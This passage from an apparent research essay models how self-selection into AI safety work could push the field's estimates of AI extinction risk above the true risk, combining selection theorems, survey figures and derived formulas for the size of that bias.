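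The outcome depends largely on how the selected items got their high scores. A score of 10 might combine a true value of 5 with an error of 5, or a true value of 0 with an error of 10. If true values and errors follow the same normal curve, two moderately large numbers are far more likely than one very large one, so a high score is good evidence of a high true value. If errors have much heavier tails than true values, one very large error is the more likely explanation.

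*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a theorem for each case. Both theorems require the true value and the error to be independent, and the true value to have a finite mean. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected items grows without limit as the cutoff rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter, then as the cutoff rises that average approaches its value without selection.

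They also simulated picking the best of up to 65,536 candidates. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising with the number of candidates. In five of the six set-ups with lognormal or Student's t errors, it rose at first, then began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 candidates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied particular pairs of distributions for true values and errors, also mostly assuming independence. When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, a stricter cutoff raises the average true value of the selected items up to a point and then has no further effect. When the errors follow a power law, a stricter cutoff raises that average at first and then lowers it, until it is back to what it was with no cutoff. It falls because an item with a low true value needs a larger error to pass, and with a power law, items that need larger errors exceed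 the cutoff by more on average. Among the selected items, a higher score can therefore go with a lower true value.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to any true value with upper and lower limits, again with independent errors. As selection gets stricter, the average true value approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off below the maximum with Laplace errors, and returns to the original average with Student's t errors. The return can be too slow to see. In a simulation with up to 512 candidates, the average true value did not decline when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom.

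These reassuring results for light tails depend heavily on errors being independent of true values. Kwa and colleagues gave a counterexample in which true values follow a standard normal curve, but only items with true values between −1 and 1 have errors, which are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then nearly all belong to those items, and the average true value of the selected items returns to zero as the cutoff rises. Gui and colleagues proved more generally that when errors are normal and their size depends on the true value, extreme selection favors items with the true value at which errors are largest, even if that value is below average. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error's tail is heavier for worse items, and the average true value of the selected items falls without limit even though errors average zero and have the same variance at every true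 value.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption but works out only two cases. In the first, the true value and the error are jointly normal, and the true value varies more than the error. Stricter selection then keeps raising the average true value, whatever the correlation between the two. In the second, the true value is exponential, and the error follows a power law constructed so that large errors go with small true values. As selection gets stricter, the average true value falls to its minimum of zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The independent cases suggest the opposite, but this result comes from one particular construction, so it doesn't show that lighter tails are generally worse.

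Noise also has a less simple effect when the errors are not normal. Lu and Smits proved that with a fixed selection rate, more noise never raises the average true value of those selected, whatever the joint distribution. With a fixed threshold, more noise can raise that average. If true values and errors are independent and normal, this happens only when more than about 80% of the population would be selected without noise.

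### Why one true value makes a difference

The AI risk model has only one true value, so a stricter cutoff can't select people for whom the true risk is higher. The theorem by Kwa and colleagues for light-tailed errors doesn't apply, because it requires true values with no upper limit. The three outcomes in Gui and colleagues' theorem become identical, because a constant has the same average and maximum.

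Selection can therefore do harm in AI safety even if people's errors are light-tailed, because in the model everything that selection adds to the entrants' average is error.

The theorems are more relevant to one person who doesn't know θ and wants to discount a private estimate. With σ = 1 and the prior from the earlier example of discounting, which was centred at 5%, the discounted estimates are:

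| Private estimate | Discounted, normal errors | Discounted, Student's t errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28% | 12.5% | 15% |
| 51% | 19% | 19% |
| 74% | 28% | 17% |
| 95.5% | 51% | 10% |

With normal errors, the discounted estimate keeps rising as the private estimate rises. But with Student's t errors, a very high private estimate is more likely to come from a huge error than from a true risk far above the prior, so the discounted estimate peaks at about 20% and then falls back toward 5%. A person with these beliefs and a cutoff of 28% would not enter the field, however high their private estimate was.

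## When people also enter for other reasons: survey figures in the formula

People join a field for many reasons besides their estimate of the risk. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded with current and former employees of large AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. So his choice of job depends on how useful he thinks his work is as well as on his estimate of the risk.

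We can include such reasons by giving each person a second number, u, which combines everything else that draws them to the field, including interest, pay, location and confidence that they can help. Suppose u follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_u, and is independent of the risk estimate x. A person now enters if x + u > c.

### Deriving the bias

The entry score is x + u. Its average in the pool is θ, and its standard deviation is S = √(σ² + σ_u²), because x and u are independent and their variances add. Entry depends only on this score, so the basic model applies to scores. The entrants' average score is therefore Sλ(z) above θ, where z = (c − θ)/S.

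Only part of that excess is error about the risk. If σ and σ_u are equal, a person whose score is 4 above the average owes 2 of it to their estimate and 2 to other reasons, on average. In general, the estimate's part of the excess equals its part of the variance, σ²/S². The entry bias is therefore

B = (σ²/S²) × Sλ(z) = ρσλ(z), where ρ = σ/S.

The number ρ is the correlation between a person's estimate and their entry score. It is 1 if only the estimate affects the score and approaches 0 as other reasons come to dominate the score.

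The table uses σ = 1 and a true risk of 5%. The middle columns hold the entry share at 1.1%, and the last two hold the cutoff at 34%, which lets in 1.1% of the pool when entry depends only on the risk estimate.

| σ_u | ρ | Bias, 1.1% enter | Entrants' average | Entry share, cutoff at 34% | Entrants' average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2.63 | 42% | 1.1% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.86 | 25% | 5.3% | 18% |
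| 3 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 11% | 23% | 7% |

At a fixed entry share, λ stays the same and the bias falls to 71% and 32% of its basic value. At a fixed cutoff, the bias falls much further, because the other reasons also bring more people in, which makes λ smaller.

Even in the third row, where other reasons for entering vary three times as much as the risk estimates do, the field's average estimate is twice the true risk. About one entrant in five in that row has underestimated the risk.

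### Entrants disagree more

When the estimate alone decides who enters, the entrants agree much more closely than the pool. Other reasons remove most of that agreement. We can split each person's error into a part that moves with the entry score, with variance ρ²σ², and a part that doesn't, with variance (1 − ρ²)σ². Selection shrinks the first part by the factor 1 − δ, where δ = λ(λ − z) as before, and leaves the second part alone. Adding them gives

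entrants' variance = σ²(1 − ρ²δ).

When 1.1% of the pool enters, δ is 0.90. The entrants' standard deviation is then 0.31σ if only the estimate matters, 0.74σ if ρ = 0.71, and 0.95σ if ρ = 0.32. Survey figures on the spread of opinion inside a field can therefore help estimate ρ.

### Reasons that are connected to the estimate

Independence between x and u is a strong assumption. Someone who finds AI impressive may both enjoy working on it and think it dangerous, which would raise ρ. If x and u are correlated but jointly normal, the formula B = ρσλ still holds, with ρ equal to the correlation between estimate and score rather than σ/S.

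That correlation can also be negative. People who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to do work that makes it more powerful. If 10% of a pool enters such work with σ = 1 and ρ = −0.32, the bias is −0.55, and a true risk of 5% becomes an average estimate of 2.9%. This matters because AI safety researchers are usually compared with AI researchers in general, who have gone through a selection of their own.

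### What surveys have found

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered the general version of the question about extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean answer was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note.

The next round was conducted in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, as SMARTmania and Portfolio both report. But the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so some of the median's doubling may reflect people's preference for round numbers.

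The figures for insiders come from a survey taken in February 2026, before an invitation-only meeting of leaders in the existential-risk and AI safety communities. Fifty-nine of them agreed to have their answers published. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

| Group | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
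| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | |
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI authors, 2024 | The same | 10% | 18.3% |
| Leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
| Audience before Soares's talk at Harvard | As for AI authors, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | about 50% | 50.5% |

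The last row fits the model poorly. Going to a talk takes much less concern than making a career of the subject, so if both groups came from the same pool and chose by their estimates, the audience should have had the lower median. Instead, its median is twice the leaders'. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap between their audience and the AI authors to self-selection, but also to different populations, the added condition, the answer format and more than two years of AI progress.

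### How noisy are the estimates?

To use the formula we need σ, and the surveys give very different values for it.

The largest value of σ comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Among its superforecasters and domain experts, the 5th and 95th percentiles for the probability of extinction from AI were about one in a million and 37%, which are 13.3 apart in log-odds. On a normal curve, those percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart, so σ is 13.3/3.29, or about 4. The calculation excludes seven people who answered exactly zero, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity.

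The estimates don't look very normally distributed, however. The midpoint between the two percentiles is 0.07%, well below even the superforecasters' median, so the low tail must be longer than the high one. σ is only about 3 when measured upward from 0.38%.

The 2023 survey of AI authors gives a smaller σ. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Because 0% has no finite log-odds, only the upper end can be used, and the distance in log-odds from the median of 5% to 70% gives a σ of 2.3. As a check, a normal curve in log-odds with that median and σ has a mean probability of 15.5%, close to the survey's 16.2%.

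For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance. With a median of 10%, this gives a σ of 1.7 and a predicted mean of 18.2%, almost exactly the mean the survey found. The two years' values of σ come from different points on the curve, so comparing them doesn't show that AI authors came to agree more.

### A cutoff on the estimate alone doesn't fit

Suppose the true risk is 5%, the median estimate of the AI authors in 2023, and 1,100 people enter from an assumed pool of 100,000, or 1.1%. If people enter based only on their risk estimates and σ = 4, the cutoff is 99.8% and the entrants' median estimate is 99.9%, far above the leaders' median of 25%.

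In this version of the model, the median would still be too high, at 44%, even if half the pool entered. About 64% of the pool would have to enter to bring it down to 25%.

Less noise brings the median closer to 25%, and σ = 0.73 matches it exactly. But then nobody in the field would have an estimate below 22%, whereas a quarter of the leaders gave 14% or less.

Errors that aren't normal could explain part of the misfit, but not all of it. One of the leaders gave 5%, so a cutoff on the estimate alone can't be higher than that. If the field contained everyone above such a cutoff and only 1.1% of the pool had entered, nearly 99% of the pool would have to put the risk at 5% or lower. But in the 2024 survey 51% of AI authors gave at least 10%. Unless the pool is very different from AI authors, many people whose estimates are high enough have stayed out for other reasons, whatever the shape of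 the errors. (Some of the leaders may also have lowered their estimates after they entered.)

### Solving for ρ

We can now ask how strongly the estimate would have to influence entry to turn 5% into 25%. The distance between them is 1.85 in log-odds, and λ is 2.63 when 1.1% of the pool enters, so

ρ = 1.85/(2.63σ) = 0.70/σ.

When other reasons influence entry this much, the entrants' mean and median log-odds are nearly equal, so the survey median can stand in for the mean.

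| σ | Entrants' median if only the estimate matters | ρ that gives 25% | Middle half of entrants at that ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 0.70 | 17% to 36% |
| 1.7 | 80% | 0.41 | 10% to 49% |
| 2.3 | 95% | 0.30 | 7% to 60% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.18 | 2% to 83% |

If σ = 4, a correlation of 0.18 between estimates and entry scores is enough. Other reasons would then vary 5.6 times as much as the estimates, and the estimate would account for only 3% of the variance in entry scores. A person choosing a career this way would hardly notice that their view of the risk played a part. If σ = 1, the estimate has to account for about half of the variance.

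The answer also depends on the size of the pool. If 11% of the pool enters instead of 1.1%, λ is 1.71, and with σ = 1, explaining the whole gap would require a ρ of 1.08. A correlation can't exceed 1, so selection couldn't explain all of it in that case.

### Using the spread of the leaders' answers

The last column of the table rules out some of these combinations. The middle half of the leaders' answers ran from 14% to 50%. With σ = 4, the formula gives a range of 2% to 83%, which is far too wide, and with σ = 1 it gives a range that is too narrow.

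In fact, the median and the spread together determine both unknowns. On a normal curve the middle half is 1.35 standard deviations wide. The distance from 14% to 50% is 1.82 in log-odds, so the leaders' standard deviation is about 1.35 and their variance about 1.81. The median requires ρσ = 0.70. Since the entrants' variance is σ² − (ρσ)²δ,

σ² = 1.81 + 0.70² × 0.90 ≈ 2.25.

This gives σ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.47. The estimate would account for about 22% of the variance in entry scores.

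The value of σ is fairly insensitive to pool size. It stays between 1.4 and 1.7 for pools of 10,000 to a million, while ρ ranges from 0.65 down to 0.38. It is also not far from the 1.7 for AI authors in 2024, which comes from different people and a different question. That is mildly encouraging, though quartiles from 59 answers are rough. The leaders' views may also have converged as they talked to one another after entering. In that case, the pool's σ would be above 1.5 and the required ρ would be smaller.

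If we start from the AI authors' median of 10% in the next survey, about a year later, instead of 5%, the gap shrinks to 1.10, and the same calculation gives σ = 1.4 and ρ = 0.30. This correlation is more than a third lower than the one from the earlier survey.

### Different questions

All of this assumes that selection produced the whole gap between 5% and 25%. The arithmetic can't test that assumption, because for almost any gap there is some ρ that fits.

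Some of the gap must come from differences between the questions. The leaders estimated the risk from all causes, including pandemics and nuclear war, whereas the AI authors considered only AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In May and June 2026, it asked a panel of experts about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI. Two-thirds of the leaders' 25% is 17%, which would reduce the gap from 5% to 1.33, compared with 1.85 before the adjustment. The fraction could easily be different for extinction and disempowerment. The leaders' question also had a deadline of 2100, which would lower their estimates relative to those of the AI authors, who had no deadline.

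Expectations about progress make a larger difference. The same panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe on that scale by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. These estimates differ by 1.69 in log-odds, nearly as much as the gap we are trying to explain. Two groups could agree on how dangerous each kind of progress would be and still give very different overall estimates because one expects faster progress.

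AI safety researchers do seem to differ from other researchers in this way. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. Average agreement that "existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" was 3.57 among safety researchers, 2.40 among academics and 2.29 in industry. People may therefore have entered AI safety because they expected AGI soon, and only indirectly because of their risk estimates.

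### Knowledge instead of selection

Insiders may also give higher estimates because they know more. In Field's survey, the least concerned participants were the least familiar with AI safety ideas such as instrumental convergence. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to share intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Among the academics, 70% had never heard of the idea or had only heard the name. Academics also agreed much more than safety researchers that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, with average ratings of 3.27 and 1.57.

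We would expect this if learning about the arguments makes people more worried, but also if worried people go and read about them. A test of safety vocabulary partly measures who already belongs to the field. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so they didn't simply know more about everything. The comparison is also small, with only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

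AI Impacts found that AI authors who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave similar or only somewhat higher risk estimates. This is some evidence against the knowledge explanation, because the difference should have been larger if thinking about the subject were enough to move people from 5% to 25%. But people can think a lot about a subject without knowing its literature.

Knowledge and selection can each explain part of the gap. Suppose knowledge correctly raises the leaders' estimates by half the gap in log-odds. The true risk is then about 12%, and the pool's 5% is too low because most people haven't seen the evidence. Selection has to produce only the other half, so the required ρ falls from 0.47 to about 0.25. If knowledge accounts for the whole gap, ρ is 0 and the leaders' estimate is right.

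### Who answers the survey

Answering a survey is also a kind of entry, so the same formula applies. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, which gives a λ of 1.55. If σ = 2.3, a correlation of only 0.1 between people's estimates and their willingness to answer would add 0.36 to the respondents' average. A median of 3.5% among everyone contacted would then appear as 5%.

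Grace, who led the survey, argued in the October 2025 *FAQ* from AI Impacts that bias of this kind is probably small. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Most persuasively, respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, and so had no obvious reason to take part out of concern, had the same median as the whole group, 5%.

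The most interested respondents are too few to move the median much. Only 10.3% said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs, a group that should include nearly all the AI safety researchers in the sample. If every one of them were above the median and we removed them all, the median would fall from 5% to 3.8%, with σ = 2.3. The actual fall would be smaller, because some of them gave low estimates.

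The known differences in response rates don't all inflate the estimates either. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and their median risk estimate was higher. The 2024 round had a lower response rate, about 10%, and Portfolio adds that it probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less.

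So response bias probably doesn't explain why AI authors' median is as high as 5%, but AI authors may still be an unrepresentative sample of the pool. If people who are very worried about AI avoid AI research, the authors' median is too low to serve as the true value, and the calculation counts some of the authors' downward bias as upward bias in the safety field.

### Measuring ρ directly

A better way to find ρ would be to ask people for their estimates before they choose a career and then see who enters the field. This would separate selection from anything they learn afterwards. The combinations of σ and ρ that fit the 25% median imply very different results for such a study. With σ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.47, people who put the risk at 19% would enter about four times as often as people who put it at 5%, the assumed true value. They would enter only 1.2 times as often with σ = 4 and ρ = 0.18,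 and about 60 times as often with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.70.
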